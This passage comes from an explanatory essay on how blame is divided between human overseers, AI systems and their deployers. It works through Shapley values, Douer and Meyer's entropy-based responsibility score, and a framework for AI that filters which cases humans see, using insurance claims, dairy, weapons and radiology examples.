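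Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, offer a better test of over-blaming: no person or group should get more blame than the harm they could have prevented by themselves. In the two-player claims case, the Shapley value passes, since 0.07 is less than 0.1 and 0.57 is less than 0.6. With the insurer added and only this reviewer to do the checking, it fails, because the reviewer gets 0.28 but could have prevented only 0.1 alone. The developer, who could have prevented the most, gets 0.43 and is not over-blamed. In this case, the Shapley value over-blames a weak player whose usefulness depended on someone else.

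Triantafyllou and colleagues also found a fault that bears directly on oversight. They prove that no method can have all four of these properties:

- The blame adds up to the total avoidable loss.
- Players who contribute equally get equal blame.
- Players who contribute nothing get none.
- Nobody gets more blame for acting in a way that leads to an equal or better result, if everyone else acts as before.

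The Shapley value has the first three properties, so it lacks the last. In the paper's simulation, one agent steers a character across a grid with hazards, and a second agent can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so, much as an overseer would. When the second agent correctly understood the first agent's mistakes, and so acted as well as it could, its blame was not at its lowest.

For example, suppose that 60 of 100 recommended denials in the claims case are wrong, that the reviewer has no time to read any of them, and that wrongly denying a claim is as bad as wrongly paying one. A reviewer who approves the whole batch lets through 60 mistakes. A reviewer who pays every claim makes only 40, the fewest anyone could make without reading them.

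The Shapley value assigns 10 mistakes to the reviewer who approves the agent's recommendations and 20 to the reviewer who pays every claim. The second reviewer gets twice the blame, even though paying every claim was a sensible response to an agent that really was broken. Switching to paying every claim would have prevented 20 of the first reviewer's mistakes, but no further mistakes if the developer had fixed the agent, and the average of 20 and 0 is 10. The second reviewer could not have prevented any mistakes by acting alone. But if the developer had fixed the agent, paying every claim would have been a poor policy, and going back to approving the recommendations would have prevented 40 mistakes. The average of 0 and 40 is 20.

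Triantafyllou and colleagues propose an alternative called *average participation*. For each possible group, it divides the loss the group could have prevented into equal shares for the members who make a difference, then averages each party's shares over all the groups. This satisfies a weaker form of the fourth property but does not require the shares to add up to the whole loss. In the two-player case, however, the reviewer gets (0.1 + 0.32 + 0)/3 = 0.14, twice the Shapley share, and the developer gets 0.31, so the reviewer's part of the total rises from 11% to 31%.

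### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

All these methods for making shares add up assume there is a total to divide. In *Sharing Responsibility* (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected the idea that there is a fixed amount of responsibility, which leaves each person with less when more people are involved. Philosophers who agree with him call this idea the *pie fallacy*.

Two cases illustrate their argument. In the first, an assassin shoots a man dead. In the second, another assassin's bullet hits the man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. The first assassin does, intends and knows the same things in both cases, so it is hard to see why the second bullet should make him less responsible. Yet his score falls from 1 to 1/2 on both the degree of responsibility and the Shapley value.

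In a third case the victim is so tough that it takes both bullets to kill him. Zimmerman held that each assassin is still as responsible as a lone killer. Any shot kills only if other conditions hold, such as the absence of a wall, and he saw no reason to treat another person's shot differently. Some who otherwise agree with him think each assassin is less responsible here, because his shot was only part of what killed the man. (Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1 for each, since both shots are but-for causes.) Even on this view, the reduction doesn't depend on the other assassin's guilt, since it would be the same if the second gun had fallen off a shelf and gone off by accident.

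A wrong denial is like the third case because it requires both a recommendation and an approval. If an accidental shot reduces the assassin's responsibility as much as a deliberate one does, then the agent's recommendation can reduce the reviewer's responsibility even though the agent cannot deserve blame. The reviewer does not have to take on the agent's share of the blame unless one assumes that blame must add up to 100%.

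Someone who rejects the fixed total could still use numbers, most obviously by assigning each party the harm it could have prevented alone, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call its *marginal contribution*. The reviewer gets 0.1 and the developer 0.6. These add up to 0.7, although the two could have prevented only 0.64 together, because the method counts the overlap twice. Triantafyllou and colleagues treat this as over-blaming the group. Zimmerman would not see it as a defect, since two people can each be fully to blame for failing to prevent the same thing. The Shapley value, by contrast, reduces the reviewer's figure from 0.1 to 0.07 only because the developer could also have done something, and it is hard to explain to the patient why the developer's carelessness should count in the reviewer's favour.

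The best case for shares comes from compensation. A patient who is owed $10,000 should receive $10,000 in total, but charging both parties at the same rate would count the overlap twice and produce $10,938. Scaled to the loss, the Shapley shares are $1,094 for the reviewer and $8,906 for the developer. Friedenberg and Halpern cite work by Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to cases where the damage one person does depends on what others did earlier, and found that the results fit some past court decisions. But this argument is about money, and a debt shrinks when someone else pays part of it. If a reviewer approved denials without reading them while watching television, nothing the developer admits to changes what the reviewer did.

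The numbers are therefore probably safer for ranking people by blame than for dividing blame into shares. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) similarly suggests that the order given by a responsibility measure is meaningful, although the particular numbers may not be. Baier and colleagues warn that their shares compare players only within a single game, so a reviewer's 11% in one case and a driver's 30% in another would not show that the driver was more to blame.

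Giving up the fixed total also changes what it means to call an overseer a scapegoat. People may have blamed Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, too much and Uber too little, but these are separate mistakes, and finding more fault with Uber does not automatically mean finding less with her. Showing that she deserved less blame requires evidence about her own position, such as how long anyone can stay alert alone in a car that drives itself.

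The company also helped put her in that position. Tadros (2020) argues in *Distributing responsibility* that social structures influence who will be responsible for what, and that the resulting distribution can be fair or unfair in itself. If an insurer knows its agent's error rate and gives one reviewer 300 recommended denials a day to approve, it has decided in advance who will have approved the wrong ones. The reviewer could reasonably object to that before any patient has gone untreated, when there is not yet any blame to divide.

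## How much does the overseer contribute when the AI does most of the work?

The degree of responsibility and the Shapley value don't measure how much of the work each party does, because both depend on what each party could have changed. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, instead look at how well the AI's recommendations predict the final decisions. They reason that the overseer contributes nothing if the recommendations predict every decision, and contributes more the harder the decisions are to predict.

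### Entropy

Their measure of unpredictability is *entropy*, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for studying communication. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) *bits* of surprise. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, an outcome with a one-in-eight chance carries 3, and a certain outcome carries none. The entropy of a decision Z is its average surprise, with each possible outcome z weighted by its probability:

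H(Z) = Σ p(z) × log₂(1/p(z))

A fair coin has an entropy of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit, the most that a choice between two options can have. If a choice goes one way 98% of the time, the usual outcome carries about 0.03 bits of surprise and the rare one 5.64, so the entropy is

0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64 = 0.14 bits

If Y is the AI's output, the *conditional entropy* H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. To calculate it, one groups the cases by the AI's output, finds the entropy of Z within each group, and averages these entropies, weighted by group size.

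### The score

The ResQu score is the fraction of the uncertainty that remains:

score = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Douer and Meyer use a measure that they interpret as the human's share of causal responsibility. It is 0 if the AI's output determines every decision, and 1 if the output doesn't help predict the decisions.

In the claims case, half the recommendations are to deny and half are to pay, and the reviewer follows 98% of each. The final decisions are therefore also evenly split, so H(Z) = 1. When the AI recommends denial, 98% of the final decisions are denials and 2% are payments, which gives an entropy of 0.14. The entropy is the same when it recommends payment, so H(Z|Y) = 0.14 and the score is 0.14/1 = 0.14. The reviewer changes 2% of the decisions but gets a 14% share because rare outcomes contribute disproportionately to entropy.

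Whether the remaining 0.86 belongs to the agent depends on which party the formula starts with. The reviewer has the final say, so knowing the reviewer's choice is enough to know the decision, and swapping the two parties in the formula gives the agent a score of 0. The 0.86 is an overlap that can be predicted from either the agent's recommendation or the reviewer's choice. The Shapley value would split it evenly, giving the reviewer 0.57 and the agent 0.43. Crediting the whole overlap to the agent makes sense if the reviewer simply copies the recommendation, which came first, but much less sense if the reviewer would have reached the same decision alone.

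### When the AI is the better detector

Douer and Meyer apply the score to an autonomous weapon that finds possible targets and leaves a person to decide whether to engage them. They use *signal detection theory*, a standard model of how well a detector distinguishes signal from noise. Each object produces a reading. Readings are higher on average for real targets than for harmless objects, but the two ranges overlap. The detector's *sensitivity*, written d′, is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. With its cutoff halfway between the averages, a detector with a d′ of 0.6 classifies 62% of objects correctly, and one with a d′ of 3 classifies 93% correctly.

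The person and the AI each have their own reading of the object and their own sensitivity. The AI reports "target" or "noise", and an ideally rational person then does the following:

1. Update the odds. Let p be the proportion of objects that are targets, and suppose the AI flags a fraction h of real targets and a fraction f of harmless objects. After a "target" report, the probability of a target is ph / (ph + (1 − p)f).
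2. Set a cutoff. The worse it is to hit something harmless, the stronger the person's own evidence must be. In the main example a fifth of the objects are targets, and without any report from the AI the person's reading would have to be about 2.7 times likelier to come from a target than from noise. A "target" report lowers that requirement and a "noise" report raises it.
3. Compare the reading with the cutoff and decide.

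The more reliable the AI, the further apart the two cutoffs are, and the more often the person ends up agreeing with it. The score therefore falls as the AI's sensitivity rises relative to the person's:

| AI's sensitivity divided by the person's | Person's score |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Close to 1 |
| 1, both sensitivities low | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 1, both sensitivities high | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Above 2 | Below 0.2 |
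| Above 3 | Close to 0 |

When the person and the AI are equally good, the score depends on how good they are. The person mostly ignores a weak AI because it adds little to what they already know, but a strong AI is worth listening to even for someone just as capable.

These figures apply when the person and the AI have similar priorities. If the AI is three times as sensitive as the person but their cutoffs differ by a factor of more than ten, the person's score rises from under 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. An AI that treats false alarms as almost harmless will flag far too much for someone who wants to avoid them, so that person has to rely more on their own judgment.

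The model also assumes that the person knows exactly how good the AI is and has evidence independent of the AI's. That independence is doubtful for a claims reviewer, who reads the same file as the agent and may misread it in the same way.

### Approving and interrupting

The same weapon could have a person in the loop, so that it fires only if they authorise it, or on the loop, so that it fires unless they abort. Either way, the person has the same information, the same two options and the final say. The model contains only the AI's output, the person's choice and the result, so both arrangements get the same score as long as the person would make the same choices in each.

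The formula leaves out time, effort and people's tendency to accept the default. If a weapon fires after five seconds and the overseer on the loop needs ten to decide, the overseer cannot affect the outcome. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that they neglect timing. In a detection experiment with 400 participants, reported in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025), people contributed less to the outcome when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when it only advised them. Overseers on the loop will therefore probably score lower in practice than people who only receive advice, even though the formula treats the two arrangements alike.

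### What people did in the laboratory

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on 60 students in a simulated quality-control job. Each student saw a series of rectangles and had to reject the defective ones, which were longer on average and made up 40% of the total. An automated aid showed a red or green light for each rectangle. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

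Half the students saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart (a d′ of 1), and half saw easier ones (2.3). Everyone worked through 100 rectangles with a weak aid, which was right 69% of the time, and 100 with a strong aid, which was right 87% of the time. The first 50 in each set were for practice. Douer and Meyer then calculated each student's score from their actual choices and compared it with that of an ideally rational person:

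| Student | Aid | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Strong | Strong | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The model predicted the order well but badly underestimated how much weak students would interfere with a strong aid. Together, the student and the aid had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone, so these students would have done better to follow the light every time. In this case, a higher score meant that the student contributed more and the decisions were worse.

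A second experiment, with 30 students all doing the hard task, produced nearly the same result for the strong aid, a measured score of 0.43. The students also used an equally sensitive aid with a much lower threshold for raising the alarm. It caught 99.6% of defects but also flagged 65% of good items. The model predicted that students would rely on this aid much less, with a score of 0.73. They did, and the measured score was 0.85.

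Across the six conditions, the correlation between the predicted and measured averages was 0.98, but a correlation can be this high even when one prediction is off by a factor of nearly four.

The students also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, weak students gave themselves 2.5 with the strong aid and 4.3 with the weak one, while strong students gave themselves 3.9 and 4.9. These ratings followed the measured scores closely, but they depended more on how good the students thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed. The task was simple and gave immediate feedback, so a claims reviewer, who may never learn which denials were wrong, would probably judge their contribution less accurately.

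### Coin tosses and agreement

The score measures how much the person affects the decisions, whether or not the effect is good. A reviewer who ignores the files and tosses a coin scores 1, because the agent's recommendations become useless for predicting the outcome. A reviewer who studies each file independently but always reaches the agent's answer scores 0, as does one who accepts every recommendation without opening a file.

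The table compares several ways of doing the reviewer's job. The rows for careful checks again assume that these checks catch 80% of wrong denials and raise no false alarms, and that the reviewer approves everything else.

| Way of working | Score | Wrong denials stopped per day | Right denials overturned per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for every recommendation | 1 | 1.5 | 148.5 |
| Follow 98%, depart at random | 0.14 | 0.06 | 5.94 |
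| Check all 300 denials carefully | 0.034 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Check 40 denials carefully | 0.006 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Approve everything unread | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse every recommendation | 0 | 3 | 297 |

The reviewer's entire score of 0.14 in the claims case comes from random departures, which stop almost no wrong denials. A reviewer with time to check all 300 denials carefully would stop 40 times as many wrong denials but score only about a quarter as much. Even a reviewer who caught every wrong denial would score only 0.04, because there are so few to catch. The last row shows a different absurd result, in which a reviewer who reverses every decision scores 0 because the reversals are perfectly predictable.

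The agreement problem also affects people who are better than the AI. Suppose a student in the first experiment never looked at the light and never made a mistake. The strong aid was right 87% of the time, so its light would still predict most of the student's decisions, and the student would score only 0.56. With the weak aid, the same student would score 0.89. Douer and Meyer offer a proof that the score approaches 1 as the person becomes much more sensitive than the AI, but it assumes that the person's choices then become independent of the AI's output. Two good detectors will agree on most objects even if neither influences the other. The result therefore holds if the AI becomes useless, but not if the AI stays good and the person becomes even better.

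Counting only the uncertainty explained by whether a recommendation was right (T) would fix part of this problem. This quantity, H(Z|Y) − H(Z|Y,T), is 0 for the coin-tosser and for the reviewer who departs from recommendations at random, and 0.030 for the one who checks all 300 denials. But someone has to find out which recommendations were right to calculate it, and a reviewer who always agrees with the agent still gets 0.

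### A false alarm at the dairy

Outside observers may rate an overseer's contribution quite differently from the value the formula gives. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) put 60 students in pairs, with one doing a quality-control task with an automated aid while the other watched. Both groups gave similar ratings overall, but the students doing the task tended to attribute bad outcomes to the aid's limitations, while those watching gave too little weight to its capabilities.

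*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) found a sharper disagreement at an Israeli cheese factory. Sensors signal to the control room when a milk container is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor signals that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator trusts the signal, the detergent ruins the milk.

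An alert is right 99.975% of the time. Operators, relying on memory, judge correctly about 90% of the time whether a container is empty. Even when an operator believes that the container still has milk in it, the alert is right 99.775% of the time. Flushing a container that still has milk in it costs 5,040 shekels on average, while going to look at an empty one delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750. For an operator who suspects a false alarm, the expected cost of mistakes is therefore

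Obey the alert: 0.00225 × 5,040 = 11 shekels

Go and look: 0.99775 × 750 = 748 shekels

The best policy is always to obey, which gives a ResQu score of 0. Douer and colleagues then described to five employees a case in which an operator obeyed a false alarm and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story had little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held him fully responsible, and the production-line worker largely agreed. When the loss was 2,000 shekels and the alert had come at a more plausible time, the supervisor, the quality manager and the financial officer assigned him only partial responsibility.

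In a third story, the operator went to check and found that the alert was right. Most of the five people approved of his decision to check, but some still held him responsible for the delay. These answers come from only one person in each role, so they are anecdotes, as Douer and colleagues say.

They treat the managers' view as a bias, but the managers had an argument. In the first story, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full container usually lasts four hours. The operator could have called him. The 99.975% is an average over all alerts, and an alert so soon after filling is far more likely to be false. But the dairy gets about 3,900 alerts a month, so asking the supervisor about every one would take thousands of questions to prevent one loss. The average isn't enough to decide whether this operator had a reason to ask about this alert, because that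 depends on what he knew that morning.

### Measures for a single event

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, acknowledge that their original score doesn't work for a single event, because one decision has no distribution from which to calculate entropy. They apply the same formula to records of a series of past decisions, and propose two new measures for single decisions.

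One is the person's share of the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of how likely each possible state of affairs was: s, based only on the system's output, h, based only on what the person observed, and c, which combines both correctly. If D is the distance between two such estimates, then

information share = D(c, s) / (D(c, s) + D(c, h))

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical estimates and 1 for estimates that have no possibility in common. The share is 0 if the person's evidence changes nothing (c = s) and 1 if the system's output changes nothing (c = h).

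The other measure is how reasonable the person's action was. If U is the expected value of an action, given the combined estimate, then

reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action)

The best action scores 1, and the score falls quickly as the chosen action gets worse.

In Douer and Meyer's example, a system reports a signal, which puts the probability that a signal is present at 72%. The person's own reading alone would put it at 1%, and combining the two gives 8%. The combined estimate is at a distance of 0.58 from the system's estimate and 0.16 from the person's, so the person's information share is 79%. The person rejects the signal, which turns out to be real. Given the example's payoffs, rejecting had an expected value of 7.6 and accepting −8.4, so the decision has a reasonableness of 1 even though it turned out to be wrong.

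These measures address both objections to the original score. An overseer who tosses a coin without reading anything has an information share of 0. One who independently finds evidence that is as strong as the AI's and supports the same conclusion has a share of 0.5 rather than 0. In the claims case, a reviewer whose careful check turns up an error has a share of 1, because the error determines the right decision whatever the agent recommended, and approving the denial anyway would be unreasonable.

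The reasonableness figure has its own weakness. It depends on the units used for the payoffs, so only its ranking of the actions is reliable. In the example, accepting the signal was 16 points worse than rejecting it, which gives a reasonableness of almost 0. Dividing every payoff by ten, for instance by counting in tens of dollars instead of dollars, reduces the gap to 1.6 and raises the reasonableness of the same action to 0.2.

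A more serious problem is that both measures take as given the information the person had when deciding. A reviewer who watches television and approves a denial unread knows only that the agent is right 99% of the time, so approving is better than rejecting unless a wrong denial is more than 99 times as bad as a wrong payment. The reviewer's information share is 0 and their reasonableness may well be 1, although the obvious complaint is that they never read the file. Including "check the file first" among the available actions can fix this, as Douer and colleagues did at the dairy with "go and look". The result then depends on how burdensome a check is and whether the reviewer had time for it.

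Douer and Meyer suggest applying the measures to the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a rogue trader in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. The bank's chief executive and the two heads of its equities business resigned. Whether ignoring the warning was reasonable depends on how many false warnings those systems produced, which Douer and Meyer don't report.

### Excuse or failure?

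A low ResQu score may mean that the overseer had too little influence to deserve blame, or that the overseer deserves blame for not exerting the influence the job required.

Douer and Meyer lean towards treating a low score as an excuse. They warn that an overseer's role responsibility can far exceed their causal responsibility, and that blaming people for more than they contributed exposes them to unjustified liability and needless guilt. In one of their examples, a weapons operator sits in a closed room and presses a button to authorise a shot whenever a light comes on. The operator knows only that the light is on, and nobody else in that room could do any better. The operator's score of 0 is a good excuse for hitting the wrong target, though perhaps not for agreeing to authorise shots blindly.

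The reviewer who watches television also scores 0, but has the files and enough time to read 40 of them properly. According to *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, people who share a task with an automated system can feel less responsible for it and unconsciously leave it to the system. That may explain the reviewer's behaviour, but it hardly excuses it, because the reviewer's fault is contributing nothing and so the lack of contribution can't also be a defence.

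We can tell these cases apart by imagining a diligent person in the overseer's place, but the score is a poor measure of what that person would achieve. A diligent reviewer in the claims case scores 0.006, which is hard to distinguish from 0, but stops a wrong denial about every three days. When an AI is right 99% of the time, a good overseer should rarely intervene, so their score will be low even if they catch every mistake. If those mistakes are deadly, catching them may be the only reason to have an overseer.

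The score is more useful for judging the job than the person doing it. If an insurer calculates in advance that its reviewer can have little influence on decisions, it should not present that reviewer as a safeguard. Douer and Meyer also propose using the score to gauge whether human control is "meaningful", as some laws and policies require, but it would make a bad target. An insurer whose reviewers accept every recommendation could raise their score from 0 to 0.14 by telling them to overturn one in 50 at random. Each reviewer would then refuse about six claims a day that the agent had recommended paying, and would hardly ever stop a wrong denial.

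## What if the AI decides which cases and options the human sees?

So far, the reviewer in the claims case has seen every recommendation, if only for 48 seconds each. One way to reduce the overload is to let the agent settle the cases in which it has high confidence and send the reviewer only the rest. This gives the reviewer more time for each case, but it also lets the agent determine which of its mistakes the reviewer has a chance to catch.

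Some medical AI already decides which cases a human sees. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that at least one radiologist still reads every exam the software does not classify as clearly normal. The software could spare radiologists a lot of reading, since Vara says about 97% of screening images are normal (The Next Web, *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*). In the UK, autonomous reporting of X-rays is still illegal because a human operator has to sign off every report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*).

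### Blame for installing a filter

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, who argued that the Shapley value over-blames the biggest contributor, designed their own framework partly for systems in which the AI decides which cases a human sees. In their main example, an AI estimates the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. If the estimate is above an upper limit or below a lower one, the AI's diagnosis stands. If it falls between the two, the AI *flags* the case and a doctor decides.

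The framework first scores the arrangement as a whole. Let a be the decision to use the filtered system, a′ the decision to have people do everything, and φ a wrong diagnosis. Then

δ(a, a′) = max(0, Pr(φ given a) − Pr(φ given a′))

This is the rise in probability that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, and Qi, Schölkopf and Jin also discount it, here for the efficiency that the filter brings. But the action being judged is now the decision to install the filter, so the score applies to whoever made that decision, usually the deployer, and not to the doctor. If the filtered system makes fewer mistakes overall than doctors would, the score is 0, even when the filter has harmed a patient whose pneumonia a doctor would have spotted.

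For individual mistakes there is a separate rule. An error is *avoidable* if the human-only system would have got the case right, and *inevitable* if the human-only system would have got it wrong too. Responsibility then goes as follows:

| Error | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable | The human who decided | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Avoidable | No separate rule | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

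The distinction between avoidable and inevitable errors is the but-for test applied to the flag. In the claims case, let F be 1 if the agent flags a denial and 0 if the denial takes effect unseen. The equation for the harm becomes

Y = A × max(1 − F, H)

where H is now what the reviewer decides, or would decide if asked. Without a flag, Y = A, and the reviewer's judgment makes no difference. Changing F from 0 to 1 prevents the harm only if H would have been 0, meaning that the reviewer would have rejected the denial. So the missing flag is a but-for cause of an avoidable error but not of an inevitable one. The reviewer's degree of responsibility is 0 for an unflagged avoidable error. For an unflagged inevitable one it is 1/2, because H would decide the outcome once F was changed to 1. That is a strange result for someone who never saw the denial, since H then records only what they would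 have decided.

### 158 wrong diagnoses

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin tried the method on a public set of chest X-rays. A basic neural network served as the AI, and ResNet-18, a stronger image model from 2016, stood in for the doctor. Because both models are very old by the field's standards and no doctor took part, the results illustrate the method but don't show how today's systems or radiologists perform.

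They measured performance by the *F1 score*, which combines the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are right with the share of real pneumonia cases found. The stand-in doctor scored 0.896 alone, and the filtered system scored 0.831. The filtered system made 158 errors:

- 73 were avoidable. The AI was confident and wrong, and the stand-in would have been right.
- 83 were inevitable and unflagged.
- 2 were inevitable and flagged.

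Qi, Schölkopf and Jin treat the fall of 0.065 in the F1 score as the degree of blameworthiness for using the filter. Their definition instead uses the rise in the probability of an error, which the F1 score doesn't measure because it ignores healthy patients correctly diagnosed as healthy. The F1 scores do allow a rough estimate of that rise. With 158 errors, a score of 0.831 implies about 388 correct pneumonia diagnoses. If the stand-in alone made about as many correct pneumonia diagnoses, its score of 0.896 implies roughly 90 errors, so the filter added about 68. The probability of an error would then have risen by 0.11 if the test contained 600 images and by 0.06 if it contained 1,200.

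In the same estimate, the stand-in made about 90 errors alone, but only 85 of the filtered system's errors were inevitable. The weaker AI must therefore have got about five cases right that the stand-in would have got wrong. These cases count in the filter's favour in the overall score, but the rule for individual errors has no category for them.

Using a machine as the doctor also hides a practical difficulty. Anyone can run ResNet-18 on the X-rays it was never shown and see which ones it gets wrong. With a real radiologist, someone has to find out afterwards what the radiologist would have said, and a radiologist who knows that a patient turned out to be ill will look harder. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. This gives a much fairer estimate of how many errors are avoidable, but it is slow when errors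 are rare and can't show what would have happened to a given patient.

### Responsible for the inevitable

The weakest part of the rule is the top left cell of the table, where the human is responsible for inevitable errors that the AI flagged. By definition, the people in the human-only system would have made the same mistake. The AI did the only useful thing it could, which was to ask for help, and the doctor gave the best answer they could. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's reason is that human capabilities set the limits of the system. That explains the error, but it is a reason to excuse the doctor rather than blame them. Porter and colleagues' conditions for responsibility require that a person had a practical possibility of not causing the outcome. Taken literally, the rule assigns responsibility exactly where this possibility is missing, and so builds a moral crumple zone into the definition.

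"Inevitable" can be read more charitably to mean only that this human-only system would also have erred. A more careful doctor, a second opinion or a CT scan might still have revealed the pneumonia, so some flagged errors in this category will be the doctor's fault. But the category also contains X-rays on which nobody could have seen anything, and the rule treats the two alike. Separating them requires asking what a competent doctor with a reasonable amount of time would have done, which is the replacement test used for the Tempe driver.

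The designer of the flagging is held responsible for unflagged inevitable errors, even though a flag would not have changed the diagnosis, on the ground that an AI should always consider asking for help. That duty is defensible, since a hospital could reasonably object to software that is confidently wrong on hard cases, even if its own doctors would also have been wrong. But responsibility for the same wrong diagnosis of the same X-ray then moves from the designer to the doctor as soon as the AI flags it. If the AI had flagged all 158 errors, the stand-in would have corrected 73 and repeated the other 85. The doctor would then have been responsible for all 85 remaining errors, instead of 2 of the original 158.

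The claims case shows the same drift. Suppose the agent flags 40 of the 300 recommended denials each day, the reviewer checks all 40 carefully, and the other 260 take effect without review. Suppose also that one in five wrong denials would escape even a careful check, and that the agent is as likely to flag these undetectable errors as any other wrong denial. The yardstick is a system in which people carefully check everything.

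| Wrong denials that the agent flags | Stopped per day | Missed by the reviewer | Never shown to the reviewer | Reviewer's part under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (flags at random) | 0.32 | 0.08 | 2.60 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.68 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 32% |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 100% |

The reviewer does the same work in every row and never misses an error that a careful check could reveal. As the agent's flagging improves, patients are better off, but the reviewer becomes responsible for a larger number and proportion of wrong denials.

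Flagging does change what the reviewer knows, so a higher score makes sense here. In the middle row, a flagged denial has a 5.25% chance of being wrong, compared with 1% when the reviewer saw everything. A reviewer who approves it without reading it has a degree of blame of 0.0525, about five times the earlier figure. But the higher score makes sense only for a reviewer who doesn't read the case, and Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's rule doesn't make that distinction.

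Their conclusion contains a better rule, apparently by accident. There they divide the avoidable errors, rather than the inevitable ones, into flagged and unflagged, and attribute inevitable errors to the limits of both parties. Under this rule, nobody is to blame for an error that a competent person would also have made. The designer is responsible for avoidable errors in cases the AI did not flag, and the human is responsible for those in cases it did.

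### The filter changes the human

The X-ray study had no avoidable errors in flagged cases because the stand-in gave the same reading of an image no matter who else had looked at it. People are less consistent, and a doctor who sees the AI's output as well as the X-ray, as in the framework's diagram, may follow a bad suggestion on a case they would have got right alone.

Nash and colleagues describe a slower effect. If an AI takes away the normal X-rays, radiologists are left with a higher share of subtle and complicated ones, which is tiring and makes errors more likely. Regularly seeing normal images also helps them stay confident about calling an image normal. A radiologist who has spent a year on filtered cases may therefore make mistakes they would not have made in a human-only department. Whoever introduced the filter bears some of the responsibility for these mistakes. Possible remedies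 include extra breaks or leaving some normal images among the cases radiologists review.

Another problem is choosing which human-only system to compare against. When the agent flags 70% of wrong denials, 1.32 a day get through. A team large enough to check everything carefully would let through 0.60, so by that standard the filter is worse and the insurer is blameworthy for using it. But the one reviewer the insurer actually employed would let through 2.68, which makes the filter better and δ 0. An insurer that had always understaffed its review team would therefore seem less blameworthy. It would also have fewer avoidable errors to explain, because an overworked reviewer would have missed most of them anyway.

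The thresholds for flagging also matter, and the doctor often doesn't choose them. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which an AI tuned for autonomous use caught over 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of the normal ones, so a person still had to read the rest. A looser setting would save more work but miss more disease. In Vara's product, according to AuntMinnieEurope, a monitoring system sets this trade-off, called the operating point, for each site. Yet the instructions for existing radiology AI typically make the healthcare professional responsible for every resulting decision. Nash and colleagues find it hard to see how that could apply to an X-ray that no professional has read.

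### Is disagreement blameworthy?

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's other case study has no filter. It uses essays in which 13- and 14-year-olds argue about whether computers benefit society. Two people had originally scored each essay from 1 to 6, and the final grade was normally the sum of their scores. The researchers replaced one of the two scorers with GPT-4 and compared the new totals with the true grades.

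They measured agreement by *quadratic weighted kappa*, a statistic that penalises large differences between grades more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and −1 for complete disagreement. The mixed pair scored 0.478, and Qi, Schölkopf and Jin give the degree of blameworthiness as 1 − 0.478 = 0.522.

By their own definition, blameworthiness compares the probability of a bad outcome under two arrangements, and this calculation doesn't do that. Kappa is not a probability, and one minus kappa can be as high as 2. The calculation also includes no score for a human-only system. The true grades appear to be the original human grades, so one could reply that two human graders would score exactly 1, and that subtracting kappa from 1 therefore compares the two arrangements. But this assumes the human graders are right and counts every departure from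 their grades against the mixed pair, even where GPT-4 judged the essay better. The 0.522 measures disagreement with the original graders. Whether anyone deserves blame for it depends on whether the new grades were worse and what the alternative would have required.

### Counting the options that remain

An AI can also show the overseer every case but restrict what the overseer may do about it. A measure from robotics applies quite naturally here. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, start from the idea that someone who takes away your options is partly responsible for where you end up. They compare the options you have with those you would have had if the other party had behaved as expected:

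reduction = (V_expected − V_actual) / V_expected

V is the size of your *feasible action space*, which in their paper means all the accelerations you could choose without hitting anything. They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and keep the result between −1 and 1. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023) used an earlier version that counted moves on a grid.

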